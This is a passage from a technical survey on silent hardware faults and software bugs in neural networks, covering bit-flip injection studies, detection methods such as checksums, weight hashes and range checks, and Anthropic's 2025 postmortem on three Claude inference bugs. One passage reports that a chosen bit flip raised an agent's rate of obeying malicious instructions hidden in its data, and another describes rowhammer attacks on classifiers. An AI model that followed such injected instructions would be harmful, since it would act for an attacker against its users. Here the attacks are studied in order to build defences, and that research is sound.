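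The most faithful simulations reproduce the chip's individual logic gates, including its control logic, but they are so slow that researchers can run only very small programs on them. Less detailed simulations, which describe registers and the logic between them, are still too slow for a whole language model. Tyagi and colleagues therefore simulated only selected units of an NVIDIA H100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU), on data recorded from training. They collected over 6,000 patterns of wrong output and replayed them in software on real H100s.

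Another approach alters instructions on a working GPU. Altenbernd and colleagues flip bits in the inputs of matrix-multiplication instructions and restore the inputs afterwards, so the error spreads through the real computation. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) uses the same instrumentation tool on language models during inference. The method is fast enough for complete models, but Altenbernd and colleagues acknowledge that it does not fully reproduce a real intermittent fault.

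Software-level injection is the method that takes the least computation. The tool by Huang and colleagues changes a number before or after a layer runs and adds 10% to 15% to the running time. This method doesn't model the hardware, so the experimenter has to assume which numbers a fault would corrupt and how.

Some researchers study faults on real hardware instead of simulating them. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) disturbs a chip with electromagnetic pulses, and *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) trains models on machines already known to be faulty. Using real hardware removes doubts about realism, but the experimenter has much less control over what goes wrong.

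The early campaigns tested image classifiers. A 2017 study by Li and colleagues, which Altenbernd and colleagues credit as one of the first on AI chips, showed that sensitivity depends on the network, the number format and the position of the flipped bit. In 2019, *Terminal Brain Damage* by Hong and colleagues examined bit flips as a form of attack. Much of the later work still assumes one or two random flips.

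### What a defective GPU produces

Tung, Huang and colleagues tested that assumption at gate level in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026). They simulated two processor blocks of a data-centre GPU and ran 63 small programs, each built around a basic operation such as addition or matrix multiplication. In each run they fixed one point in the logic at 0 or 1. The runs took over three million simulator-hours in total. About 25,000 runs ended in silent corruption and 28,000 in a hang or a detected error.

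The silent cases contained about 600 million wrong values. Of these, 50.7% were zeros, 48.3% were ordinary-looking numbers, and only 1.0% were infinity or NaN, the values that software most often checks for. Fewer than 40% of the ordinary-looking numbers differed from the right value by a single bit. Flips were more common in the low mantissa bits than in the exponent. The errors tended to recur at regular intervals, such as every 8 or 16 positions, because a GPU handles data in groups that share circuits.

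The share of zeros may be specific to this experiment, because the programs' output memory initially held zeros and a fault that stopped a computation left them there. A real system reuses its memory, so the values left behind could equally be old data. Faults in control logic also weigh heavily in a count of values, because one such fault often corrupted 20% to 75% of a processor block's output.

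Studies of real defective chips found just as much variety. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, report on GPUs at ByteDance. One GPU repeated a multiplication whose correct result was −8.58 × 10²⁰ and occasionally returned a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity. In another case, ECC did not react to a single flipped bit in GPU memory, which it should have repaired.

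In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 23 defective GPUs from the same company. Some failed only with particular operations or ranges of input. When the team replayed the computations that had exposed each fault, the error recurred every time on some GPUs and as rarely as once in 100 million replays on others. One GPU's results were off by less than 0.001. ECC counts, temperatures and clock frequencies showed no sign of the faults.

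These findings make software-level results harder to interpret. A random flip in a 16-bit number hits the top exponent bit one time in 16, which is more often than the gate-level data suggest. But a real defect can corrupt thousands of values at once, and can do so repeatedly. The accuracy lost to one random flip is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the harm from a bad chip.

### Language models with injected faults

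Huang and colleagues ran three language models of up to 8.5 billion parameters on 13 sets of questions and flipped one bit per run. Averaged over the models, accuracy fell by at most 4.25 points on multiple-choice tasks and 5 points on mathematics and programming. Because every run contained a fault, these figures measure the harm once an error has occurred, not how often errors occur.

The effect of a fault depended heavily on when it occurred. In a multiple-choice task, the first token is the answer. A computation error at that token lowered average accuracy on the yes-or-no questions from 83.7% to 79.5%, while an error at a later token had no effect. Longer answers are more vulnerable to corrupted weights, which stay wrong for the whole text. On one programming test, a computation error while the model was reading the prompt lowered accuracy from 42.4% to 40.2%, and a weight error at that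 stage lowered it to 38.2%. Some tokens are also more critical than others. In one mathematics problem, faults at most steps had no effect, but faults at two steps cut accuracy by up to 10%.

Models with a *mixture of experts* use only some of their weights for each token, and flips in the unused weights have no effect. On the school science questions, a weight error while the model processed the prompt lowered Phi's score by 1.4 points and that of a larger mixture-of-experts version by 0.7. A single error in the router, the small component that selects the experts, can still send the work to the wrong experts, but the router holds less than 0.1% of the weights.

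Agents can sometimes notice that a step has gone wrong and try again. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) compared over 2,400 normal agent runs with over 4,300 in which they flipped two bits of one weight. They flipped two because ECC can correct a single flipped bit. ECC can normally still detect a double flip, so the results apply to flips that ECC misses or to systems that keep running after ECC reports an error.

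Agents still completed the task in 3% to 26% of runs where the fault had produced a malformed tool call, depending on the model. They never recovered when the model repeated a single token until it reached its length limit. On smart-home tasks, accuracy fell from 75.6% to 71.4%. Over all tasks, the main model's output grew by 38%. Runs with endless repetition account for 96% of the extra text, so most of it comes from failed runs, although Rubey and colleagues attribute it to recovery. The measurements are noisy, and on one benchmark a model's completion rate was 6 points higher with faults than without, probably by chance.

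After a few faults, the agent remained fluent and its actions were well formed but wrong, for example because a number had changed. Other faults affected security, although on average faults barely changed how often agents obeyed malicious instructions hidden in the data they read. Rubey and colleagues chose one fault that had made an agent obey such instructions and replayed it across all the benchmark's tasks. The attacks' success rate rose from 31% to 43%, while the agent did its ordinary work as well as before.

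That experiment suggests why deliberate bit flips are a separate problem. Attackers can flip bits in memory and need not pick them at random. A network that tolerates nearly every random flip may still contain a few bits whose change has exactly the effect an attacker wants.

### How often chips corrupt data

*Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 1,000 in every million chips in Google's data centres silently corrupt data because of defects that factory tests missed. The figure ranged from 318 to 1,857 across 11 hardware platforms, and the true numbers may be higher because tests in the field also miss defects. Meta (2025) gives a similar figure of one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for bit flips caused by radiation, so defective chips are a much greater concern than radiation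 for networks in data centres.

A defective chip fails intermittently. In Google's tests, the median faulty processor gave a wrong output about once in 1,200 hours of checking. About ten in 10,000 chips would be defective, so together they would produce a wrong output roughly every five days. Lei and colleagues found 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours, or one per 1.9 million GPU-hours, which 10,000 GPUs accumulate in eight days. Tyagi and colleagues cite reports that Meta blamed silent corruption for six interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs, and that Google expected such corruption every week or two while training its Gemini models.

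The agreement is partly luck, since these sources count different things. ByteDance had screened its GPUs beforehand and checked only a sample of some computations. Its incidents fell from 13 in the first half of the period to 5 in the second as engineers removed bad GPUs. Most of these figures come from training, where one error can disrupt a job that runs for weeks. Chips used to answer users' questions can have the same defects, but a single odd answer doesn't interrupt anything and is easier to overlook.

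The companies disagree about ageing. Zheng and colleagues found a quarter of their faults before deployment and 40% around a year after it, and they blame gradual wear. Mitra and colleagues do not expect end-of-life ageing to be the cause, because chips usually fail much earlier. The date of detection doesn't show who is right, since a chip may be defective from the start but produce errors only under particular workloads. Zheng and colleagues also observed that error rates typically rise once a GPU starts to fail, which is better evidence of wear. Their percentages are rough because they come from only 23 GPUs.

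### Damage left over from training

Hardware errors during training can leave errors in the finished weights. Only three of the 18 incidents that Lei and colleagues found caused a visible failure. The usual warning sign is a jump in the *loss*, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce, but some faults hardly affect it.

Tyagi and colleagues trained small language models 7,664 times with simulated defects in one of 16 GPUs. Depending on the number format, 57% to 76% of the runs ended within 1% of the normal score for predicting text. But some of the models whose loss looked normal did worse than fault-free models on two language tests. For the smaller of the two models, 41.9% of runs in an 8-bit floating-point format crashed, and only 0.5% ended with a changed score. In float16, 16.7% crashed and 11.0% ended with a changed score. Crashes matter less than changed scores to users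 of the finished model, because a model whose training failed isn't deployed.

In some of these runs, the weights moved steadily away from those of the fault-free run, but this alone does not prove harm. Altenbernd and colleagues also saw the weights shift after every kind of fault they injected, and a larger shift did not always come with a larger loss.

Xia and colleagues studied which faults have lasting effects by corrupting 100,000 numbers at a time in 1% of the training steps of two small models. Errors in the queries and keys, the vectors that attention compares, barely changed the loss at first but left the largest deviations at the end of training. Errors in most other places caused larger jumps that faded. The researchers counted a deviation as significant if it exceeded the difference between repeated normal runs. That difference was under 0.0005 in the final loss, so some of the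 lasting damage may be too small for a user to notice.

If a faulty chip corrupts a model's weights during training, even the stored copy of those weights contains the damage once the model is in service. The operator then faces a fault in the model's learned behaviour.

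## Detecting corrupted weights and computations

An operator can compare a network's weights with a reference copy taken before deployment, but no such reference exists for its activations. Methods for checking activations instead test for properties that correct ones should have, such as values within a normal range or a sum that matches a second calculation.

### Error-correcting codes and weight signatures

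A parity bit shows that a bit has flipped but not which one. An error-correcting code uses several parity bits that cover overlapping groups, so the combination of failed groups identifies the flipped bit. The Hamming code, for example, places four data bits, say 1011, at positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 of a seven-bit word. The check bit at position 1 makes the number of ones even across positions 1, 3, 5 and 7. The check bit at position 2 does the same for positions 2, 3, 6 and 7, and the one at position 4 for positions 4 to 7. The stored word is 0110011. If the bit at position 6 flips, the groups covered by check bits 2 and 4 become odd, and adding those two positions gives the position of the flipped bit, 2 + 4 = 6.

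One more parity bit, covering the whole word, lets the memory controller distinguish one flip from two. After two flips, the whole word still has even parity but some groups are odd, so the controller reports an error that it cannot repair. Three flips make the word odd, as one flip does, so the controller may treat them as a single flip, change a correct bit and raise no alarm.

Memory with 64-bit words typically needs eight check bits per word, or 12.5% more storage. The controller checks each word as it reads it. *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* points out that designers often protect only selected memory blocks to limit cost. Altenbernd and colleagues add that data can also change on unprotected paths between components.

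A weight signature checks all of a network's weights at once. Before deployment, engineers compute a *hash* of the weights, a short number that almost any change to the weights would alter, and store it safely. Between inferences, the system recomputes the hash, and any difference means the weights have changed. A separate hash for each layer also shows which layer to reload.

Checking the weights takes time mainly because the chip must read all of them. A chip that reads two terabytes a second needs at least 8 milliseconds to check a model with 16 gigabytes of weights. One check a minute would take about 0.01% of the time, but the model could run on corrupted weights for up to a minute before a check detected the corruption. A hash of the weights also cannot detect a flipped bit in an activation, an arithmetic error or damage that was already there when engineers computed the reference hash.

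Operators who run several copies of a model can compare the copies' hashes. Altenbernd and colleagues cite a recommendation to do this during training, but note that a corrupted update can spread to every copy, in which case their hashes still match.

### Range limits on activations

In floating-point networks, the most harmful bit flips tend to produce very large numbers, which are easy to detect with a range check. To set one up, engineers run the network on clean data and record the smallest and largest activations at each layer. During operation, an extra step after each layer compares new activations with these limits. It can raise an alarm, or replace any out-of-range value and let the computation continue.

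*Towards a Safety Case* reports early measurements for three image classifiers, with limits taken from 143,000 training images. In ResNet-50, a widely used vision network, the upper limit ranged from 1 to 45 across layers. Flipping one random bit per image in the 32-bit weights or activations turned a right answer into a wrong one in 1.3% to 2.4% of cases. The check flagged at least 98.9% of these cases for weights and at least 99.4% for activations, and it raised no alarms when there was no fault. Of the activation flips it flagged, 2% to 18% had left the answer unchanged.

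The same experimenters also tested ways of replacing out-of-range values. With ten flips per image in the sign and exponent bits of the weights, at least half of the answers were wrong. Setting out-of-range activations to zero cut the share of wrong answers to about 1%. Setting them to the limit was less effective, especially in the two shallower networks. This makes sense because the flipped weight was usually small, so the correct activation is likely to be nearer zero than the limit. The paper gives no running times because they depended too heavily on the software framework.

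These results don't carry over to every number format. *DeepDyve* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) tested a similar check on 8-bit networks, with limits 10% beyond the normal range. On four image collections, the check caught only 3% to 13% of the wrong answers caused by random flips, since most corrupted activations stayed within the limits. Range checks also miss values corrupted to zero, because zero is a normal activation. In the gate-level simulations of a data-centre GPU described earlier, about half of the wrong values were zeros.

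### Checksums for matrix multiplication

*Algorithm-based fault tolerance*, a technique from 1984, can catch errors that stay within the normal range. It calculates sums of a matrix product in two ways and compares them. Take

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 6 \\ 7 & 8 \end{pmatrix}, \quad AB = \begin{pmatrix} 19 & 22 \\ 43 & 50 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The column sums of A are 4 and 6. Multiplying the row (4, 6) by B gives 4 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 62 and 4 × 6 + 6 × 8 = 72, which are also the column sums of AB. If a fault changes the 50 to 58, the second column of the product adds up to 80 instead of 72, so the error is in that column and has a size of 8.

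Row sums identify the row that contains the error. The row sums of B are 11 and 15, and multiplying A by the vector of these sums gives the expected row sums of the product, 41 and 93. The corrupted product has row sums of 41 and 101, so the error is in the second row. Subtracting the difference, 8, from the entry in the second row and second column restores the correct value of 50.

In *V-ABFT*, Gao, Hua and Chen (2026) describe a variant that locates the error from rows alone. It adds a second sum in which the first column counts once, the second twice, and so on. For the second row, this weighted sum should be 43 + 2 × 50 = 143, but the corrupted row gives 159. The weighted sum is off by 16 and the plain sum by 8, so the error is in column 16/8 = 2. This works only if the row contains a single error.

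Errors that cancel within a sum can't be detected from that sum. A corrupted weight can also go undetected, depending on when the system adds up the weights. Suppose the 8 in B becomes a 9 before the multiplication. The column check uses the corrupted B on both sides, so its sums agree. But if the system stored B's original row sums, 11 and 15, before deployment, the row check detects the error because the product's row sums are 43 and 97 instead of 41 and 93.

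The row check adds little arithmetic for large matrices. Multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns takes about 69 billion multiplications, and the check needs about 34 million, or 0.05%. The real overhead is higher because the check also moves data. Huang and colleagues point out that language models already spend much of their time waiting for memory.

#### How much rounding to allow

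The two sums differ slightly even without a fault, because each calculation rounds differently. The traditional threshold depends on K × u, where K is the number of products that go into each entry and u is the relative rounding error of the number format. Its derivation requires K × u to be at most 0.01. With K = 4,096, a common size in language models, K × u is about 0.0005 for float32 but 32 for bfloat16, so the threshold is unusable for bfloat16.

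Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, measured the rounding differences instead. Khosla collected about 80 million row checks from 20,000 healthy multiplications on one GPU and extrapolated the threshold at which one multiplication in a million would cause a false alarm. With this threshold, the check caught 76% of single exponent flips in the product, 78% of sign flips and 5% of flips in the upper mantissa bits. It caught none in 600 tests with flips in the lowest three mantissa bits. The method missed the 90% target for exponent flips that Khosla had set before collecting any data.

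The size of the threshold explains many of the misses. For the random matrices in this test, the threshold is a change of about 13 in a row sum, while a typical entry of the product is about 21. A flip that changes the top exponent bit from 1 to 0 shrinks an entry to almost zero, so the row sum changes only by about the entry's original size, which is often less than 13.

An earlier version of Khosla's check added all the row sums into one number and caught only 45% of exponent flips and no sign flips. Khosla also found that the analysis program mistakenly counted some faults as healthy because they made the difference infinite or undefined. A comparison such as "NaN is greater than the threshold" evaluates to false, so a detector has to test for such values separately.

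Gao and colleagues calculate a new threshold for every multiplication from the mean, largest and smallest values in each row. In bfloat16, their method raised no false alarms in 100,000 trials per setting. It caught every flip in the top four exponent bits, but at most 20% of flips in the lowest exponent bit. The perfect score is less impressive because the published rates appear to cover only flips from 0 to 1, which make a number larger and are easier to catch. No rate is given for exactly those bits that are always 1 in the test data.

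The two studies also differ on the effect of matrix size. Khosla found that detection of sign flips stayed at about 77% as K grew from 512 to 8,192, while Gao and colleagues found flips in the lower exponent bits harder to detect in larger matrices. The thresholds probably explain the difference. Khosla measured a new threshold for each size, whereas Gao and colleagues' bfloat16 threshold grew from 48 to 158 times the actual rounding difference as the matrices got larger. Gao and colleagues recommend checking the result before the chip rounds it to 16 bits, which makes the check about 1,000 times finer.

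#### Checksums in language models

Attention is harder to check than a single matrix multiplication because it applies *softmax* between its two matrix products. Softmax turns a list of scores into positive shares that add up to 1, and ordinary checksums are no longer valid after this step. *FT-Transformer* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines checksums with range limits for some of the steps between the products. This method slowed attention by 13.9% on average and ran 3.7 to 7.6 times as fast as protecting each step in a separate GPU program. *Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers* (Titopoulos, Alexandridis and Dimitrakopoulos, 2025) presents a chip design that checks the whole attention calculation with one checksum. The check adds 5.3% to the chip's area and less than 1.9% to its energy use.

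Another way to save computation is to check only the most sensitive layers. Huang and colleagues protected the multiplications that keep the list of activations the same length or shorten it. This prevented 80% to 90% of the accuracy loss from injected faults, with about 31% of the arithmetic that protecting every multiplication would need. They estimated the overhead by counting operations, so the actual delay could differ.

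*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* tested checksums in a model's linear layers by training the model on 15 machines with real defects. The training used float32 because the checksums had raised false alarms on healthy machines in bfloat16. The checksums raised frequent alarms on only one of the 15 defective machines.

The paper offers several explanations. The errors may have been too small or too rare to exceed the threshold, or they may have occurred outside the matrix multiplications. The checks also slowed the chips down, which may have made errors less likely. Khosla favours the first explanation, and Altenbernd and colleagues favour the second. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, but it does show that checks that catch most injected flips may still miss the errors of a defective chip.

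### Running the computation twice

With duplication, the system doesn't need to know what a correct result looks like. It runs the same computation twice and compares the results, or runs it three times and takes the majority. This covers every operation, including those without a useful checksum. An exact comparison works only if two healthy runs give the same result. They did in all 44 of Khosla's test cases, but Khosla warns that this holds only for one combination of GPU and software.

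A transient error is unlikely to affect both runs in the same way, but a permanent fault may if both runs use the same chip, so the second run should use different hardware. It should also use a separate copy of the weights, because one corrupted weight in a shared copy will spoil both results.

Running everything twice should roughly double the computation, but Gao and colleagues report an overhead of more than 200% for duplication, compared with an average of 12% for their checksums on the same type of AI chip. Comparing the two results may also require a tolerance if small differences are harmless. In *Enhancing AI Systems Safety and Reliability*, Turco reports that the best measure of distance between duplicated activations identified about 95% of the faults that changed a prediction.

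Huang and colleagues duplicate only one step of a language model. After the model has processed the prompt, it generates the first token twice and starts again if the two differ. This caught 82% of the harmful faults they injected up to that point and increased the wait for the first token by 3.4%. Most of the missed faults had damaged the stored context, which both attempts used, so both could produce the same wrong token. The method also relies on the model always choosing the highest-scoring token, because two fault-free attempts may differ if it picks partly at random.

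### A small network that checks a large one

DeepDyve, a system by Li and colleagues, uses a much smaller network to check a large network's answers with less computation. Both networks classify each image. If they agree, the system accepts the answer. If they disagree, it runs the large network again and accepts the second answer, regardless of the small network's answer. A mistake by the small network therefore adds time but doesn't lead to a rejected answer.

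The total overhead is the cost of the small network plus the share of images on which the two disagree. In an example by Li and colleagues, the large network is almost always right:

| Size of small network | Accuracy of small network | Repeated runs | Total overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 20% | 21% |
| 5% | 92% | 8% | 13% |
| 10% | 94% | 6% | 16% |

The smallest network causes so many repeated runs that some larger networks need less computation overall. Designers can also let the small network treat two easily confused classes, such as cats and dogs, as one. This reduces repeated runs, but the system will then miss any fault that changes a result from cat to dog.

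In tests on 8-bit networks with random bit flips, DeepDyve caught 95% of the resulting wrong answers on traffic signs, with an overhead of 2.6%. On everyday images in 200 classes, it caught 83%, with an overhead of 37%. The method therefore works best when a small network can do the task nearly as well as the large one.

The main weakness of rerunning the large network is that it only works if the fault is gone by the second run. A flipped weight stays in memory, so the network will repeat its wrong answer and the system will accept it. Reloading the weights before the second run would solve this but would lengthen the delay.

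### Test inputs with known answers

An operator can also pause normal work to run inputs whose correct outputs have been recorded. A different output suggests a fault in the machine, because the weights and the input should be the same as before. These tests suit lasting faults, since a transient error will usually have passed by the time the test runs.

In *DOC*, Turco, Bellarmino and colleagues (2025) combined a range check with test images. They injected 4,160 permanent bit flips into the 32-bit weights of ResNet-20, a small network that sorts the CIFAR-10 images into ten classes. In phase 1, the system adds up the activations after each convolutional layer and stops if the sum is more than six standard deviations above the fault-free average. In phase 2, it measures the gap between the two highest scores in the final layer. If the gap is small, a slight error could have changed the answer,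 so the system runs its test images and raises an alarm if any answer differs from the stored one.

To choose the test images, the team recorded which faults each image exposed. They picked the image that exposed the most faults, then the one that exposed the most of the remaining faults, and so on. The overheads below follow from their formula, which counts extra runs of the network:

| Test images | Wrong answers caught | Dangerous faults caught | Approximate overhead |
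|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (phase 1 only) | 98.53% | 17.22% | up to 1% |
| 1 | 99.11% | 51.32% | 6% |
| 5 | 99.62% | 86.75% | 28% |
| 21 | 99.67% | 92.50% | 116% |

Phase 1 misses only 1.4% of wrong answers, a figure that Turco and colleagues describe as a share of all critical faults. It misses a much larger share of the faults themselves, catching only about 111 of the 645 that could cause a wrong answer. Those 111 account for nearly all the wrong answers because each causes so many. According to the published rates, the other 534 or so each caused wrong answers on roughly five images in 2,000.

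A machine will normally have only one such fault at a time. If all 645 are equally likely, phase 1 has a 17% chance of catching the one that is present. The hard 1.4% matters because, with a camera that delivers 30 images a second, a fault that spoils five images in 2,000 would cause a wrong answer about every 13 seconds, and this could go on indefinitely.

Phase 2 is effective, but with 21 test images it takes more computation than running every image twice, although a second run with the same corrupted weights would not reveal the fault. Running five test images after every 1,000 camera images would add only 0.5% to the computation, but could delay detection by up to about half a minute. A hash of the weights would be simpler still for the faults in this experiment, since each changed a stored weight. Test images are more useful for detecting defective arithmetic units, which the experiment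 did not include. Some of those defects appear only with particular numbers, so the test images would have to produce these numbers during the computation.

### Consistency across an image and over time

A system can check the structure of some outputs without access to the network's internals. A segmentation network, for example, produces a mask that labels every pixel of an image with a class such as road, car or person. *APSS Metrics for Fault Detection* (Turco, Fezza and colleagues, 2025) measures the area of each class in the mask, its position, its symmetry and the number of right angles in the outlines. The method records the normal range of each property on clean street scenes and raises an alarm if any value falls outside its range.

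The team flipped the top exponent bit of randomly chosen weights and labelled 68,001 of the resulting masks by hand as critical or tolerable. The method caught 99.05% of the critical masks and rejected 1.83% of the tolerable ones. However, many of the critical masks were easy to detect. In 43% of all masks, every pixel had the same label, usually "road".

The limits are wide. The normal area for "person" runs from zero to about a third of the image, because some clean scenes contain nobody and others show people close up. A mask that is missing a single pedestrian can therefore pass all four checks. The method recognizes a collapsed network well, but its results give little evidence of whether it would catch a subtle error.

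Video also makes it possible to compare masks from consecutive frames, because a building or road should not disappear from one frame to the next and then return. This could catch a transient error that spoils a single frame. It is less useful against a permanent fault, which may corrupt every frame in a similar way, so the masks still agree.

### Flips chosen by an attacker

A detector's coverage of random bit flips may not apply to attacks, because an attacker can choose which bits to flip. In a *rowhammer* attack, a program repeatedly reads certain rows of memory until bits in neighbouring rows flip. Li and colleagues cite an attack that cut the accuracy of an 8-bit image classifier from 68.9% to 0.1% with 13 flips.

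They tested their own system, DeepDyve, and the range check against this attack. DeepDyve caught between 97.9% and nearly 100% of the wrong answers, more than it did with random flips, because the attack caused larger changes inside the network. The range check caught almost all of them on the 200-class collection but only 0.1% on traffic signs.

The attack was meant to ruin accuracy, which makes it conspicuous. But in Rubey and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, a chosen fault made an agent more likely to obey malicious instructions while its ordinary work stayed as good as before. A small checking network would catch such an attack only if its answers differed from the agent's on the few inputs that mattered. Li and colleagues also assume that attackers can't repeat an attack in time for the second run, since rowhammer takes minutes to prepare. But an attacker doesn't need to repeat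 it if the flipped weight is still in memory.

Comparing a hash of the weights with a stored reference can reveal tampering whatever the attacker's goal, because changing any weight changes the hash. The hash should be cryptographic rather than a simple sum, since an attacker could raise one weight and lower another to keep the sum the same. The reference hash must also be stored where the attacker cannot change it. Even then, the attacker can do harm until the next check.

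### Coverage, cost and delay

The figures below come from different fault models and different definitions of coverage, so they cannot be used to rank the methods. For example, catching 99% of top-bit flips may be easier than catching 76% of flips spread over all exponent bits. Turco reports that faults spread differently through identical network designs depending on the software framework used to train them, so engineers should measure coverage on their own system.

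| Method | Faults considered | Coverage | Overhead | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting code | Flips within one memory word | Repairs one, reports two | 12.5% more memory for 64-bit words | None after the word is read |
| Hash of the weights | Any change to stored weights | Practically all | One read of all weights per check | Up to the interval between checks |
| Range limits, *Towards a Safety Case* | One random flip in 32-bit weights or activations | 98.9–100% of wrong answers | Not measured | Same inference |
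| Range limits, Li and colleagues | Random flips in 8-bit networks | 3–13% of wrong answers | Very small | Same inference |
| Checksum, Khosla | One exponent flip in a bfloat16 product | 76% of flips | Not measured | Same multiplication |
| Checksum, Gao and colleagues | One flip in the top four exponent bits of a bfloat16 product | 100% of flips, apparently from 0 to 1 only | 12% | Same multiplication |
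| Selected checksums, Huang and colleagues | Injected flips in language models | 80–90% of lost accuracy | About 31% of the arithmetic for full protection | Same multiplication |
| First token generated twice, Huang and colleagues | Computation errors up to the first token | 82% of harmful faults | 3.4% longer wait for the first token | Before the second token |
| Small checking network, Li and colleagues | Random flips in 8-bit networks, assumed to be transient | 76–95% of wrong answers | 3–37% | Same inference, plus a second run |
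| Range check and five test images, Turco and colleagues | Permanent flips in 32-bit weights | 99.6% of wrong answers, 87% of dangerous faults | About 28% | Same inference, or when an uncertain answer triggers the test |
| Shape of the mask, Turco and colleagues | Top-bit flips in 32-bit weights | 99% of critical masks | Not measured | After the mask is complete |

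## Faults in the software that runs a network

A language model with correct weights and working chips can still give wrong answers, because many programs help produce each answer. A *router* sends the user's request to a server, where a tokenizer splits the text into tokens. An *inference engine* then processes the request in a batch with others, using routines that a compiler has adapted to the chip. The last layer gives every possible next token a score, and sampling code turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token. A mistake in any of these programs can make the answer wrong. Checking a hash of the weights will not reveal the mistake, and neither will repeating the run on another machine with the same software.

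### Bugs that don't crash

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines*, built the taxonomy of 929 bugs mentioned earlier from reports on five widely used engines. About 65% caused a crash and 13% caused unexpected output. In 102 cases the generated text itself was wrong:

| Sign | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Garbled characters | 37 |
| Meaningless text | 20 |
| Output that differs between engines or settings with randomness turned off | 17 |
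| Text that is far too short or never ends | 15 |
| Endless repetition | 13 |

An operator can check for most of these signs without knowing the right answer. But a user who gets fluent, slightly worse answers may have nothing definite to report. *Ekka* examines silent errors from two engines, vLLM and SGLang. The most common symptom, at 43.8%, was plausible text that scored worse on benchmarks.

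Studies disagree about how often misused programming interfaces cause bugs. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) cites an analysis that attributes about 40% of bugs in vLLM and another popular library to such misuse. Liu and colleagues found that it made up only about 7% of causes, but they counted incompatible versions and missing packages separately, which may explain part of the gap. The analysis cited in *Beyond Microservices* also found that existing tests had missed most of the bugs.

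### Three bugs at Anthropic

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping bugs that made some of its Claude models' answers worse in August and early September 2025. Anthropic runs these models on NVIDIA's GPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs.

The first was a routing error. From August 5, some requests to the Sonnet 4 model, at first 0.8%, went to servers set up for an upcoming version that could take in a million tokens of text. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work across servers sent many more requests to the wrong place, and the share peaked at 16% in one hour on August 31. The router tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same server, so some people got many bad answers while others noticed nothing. About 30% of active users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the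 wrong kind of server.

The second bug came from a wrong setting that Anthropic introduced on the TPU servers on August 25. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. A few users who asked questions in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the answer, and some got code with obvious syntax errors. Anthropic removed the setting on September 2. According to an earlier company notice quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Opus 4.1 gave worse answers for 56.5 hours from August 25 because of an update to the inference software. Those dates match the second bug, so Anthropic apparently fixed Opus 4.1 five days before Sonnet 4.

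The third bug made the most probable token disappear.

### How the most probable token disappeared

Claude's sampling code normally keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a limit such as 99%, then picks one of them at random. At a *temperature* setting of zero, it should always pick the most probable token. The model is spread over many chips, so the code must combine partial results to rank the tokens.

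The model computed the probabilities in bfloat16, which has only eight significant binary digits. The TPU's vector processor works in 32-bit numbers, so the compiler could save time by running some operations in float32. As a result, two steps that should have used the same probability could use slightly different values.

In a simplified, invented example, token A has a probability of 0.4010 and token B has 0.4000. Near 0.4, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.002 apart, and both probabilities round to 0.4004. The first step uses float32 and ranks A first, but the second uses bfloat16, treats the tokens as tied, and may choose B because B comes first in the list. If the second step keeps only B as a candidate, the program loses the token that the first step ranked highest.

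In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that the most probable token sometimes vanished at temperature zero, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they traced the problem to the precision mismatch, rewrote the sampling code and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding a compiler bug that affected *approximate top-k*, a fast routine that finds the most probable tokens. The routine is supposed to make mistakes only among the least probable tokens, but the bug sometimes made it return completely wrong results, only for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

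The bug was permanent but looked intermittent because its effects depended on which operations ran before and after it, and even on whether debugging tools were turned on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic removed the new code from Haiku 3.5 on September 4 and from Opus 3 on September 12, after user reports that fitted the bug. It also removed the code from Sonnet 4, although its engineers had been unable to reproduce the bug there. It then switched to an exact top-k routine, which was only slightly slower.

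### Why the bugs took weeks to find

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual feedback. It opened an investigation in late August. Its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), described two bugs on September 9, and the postmortem of September 17 described three.

Each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports did not point to a single cause. When complaints jumped on August 29, engineers did not immediately connect them with the change in load balancing. Privacy rules also limited their access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback.

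Anthropic had run benchmarks and tried new versions on small "canary" groups before wider release. A canary group that receives only a few bad answers looks much like any other. The benchmarks missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. aaaab3n's experiment in *KV Cache is More Robust Than You Think in Large Language Models* is an extreme example of such recovery: a model still scored 75% on a test after a bug had scrambled its key-value cache, the stored results for earlier text.

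### How many answers it takes to notice

Rare faults are hard to see in an average because random variation can hide their small effect. Suppose a model answers 80% of test questions correctly without a fault, but only 40% when a fault affects the request. If the fault affects 0.8% of requests, average accuracy falls by 0.32 percentage points (0.008 × 40).

An engineer compares one set of answers from before a software change with another set from after it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop d at the 5% significance level, each set needs roughly

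$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

answers, where p is the normal accuracy, here 0.8.

| Requests affected | Average accuracy | Answers needed in each set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 79.68% | about 245,000 |
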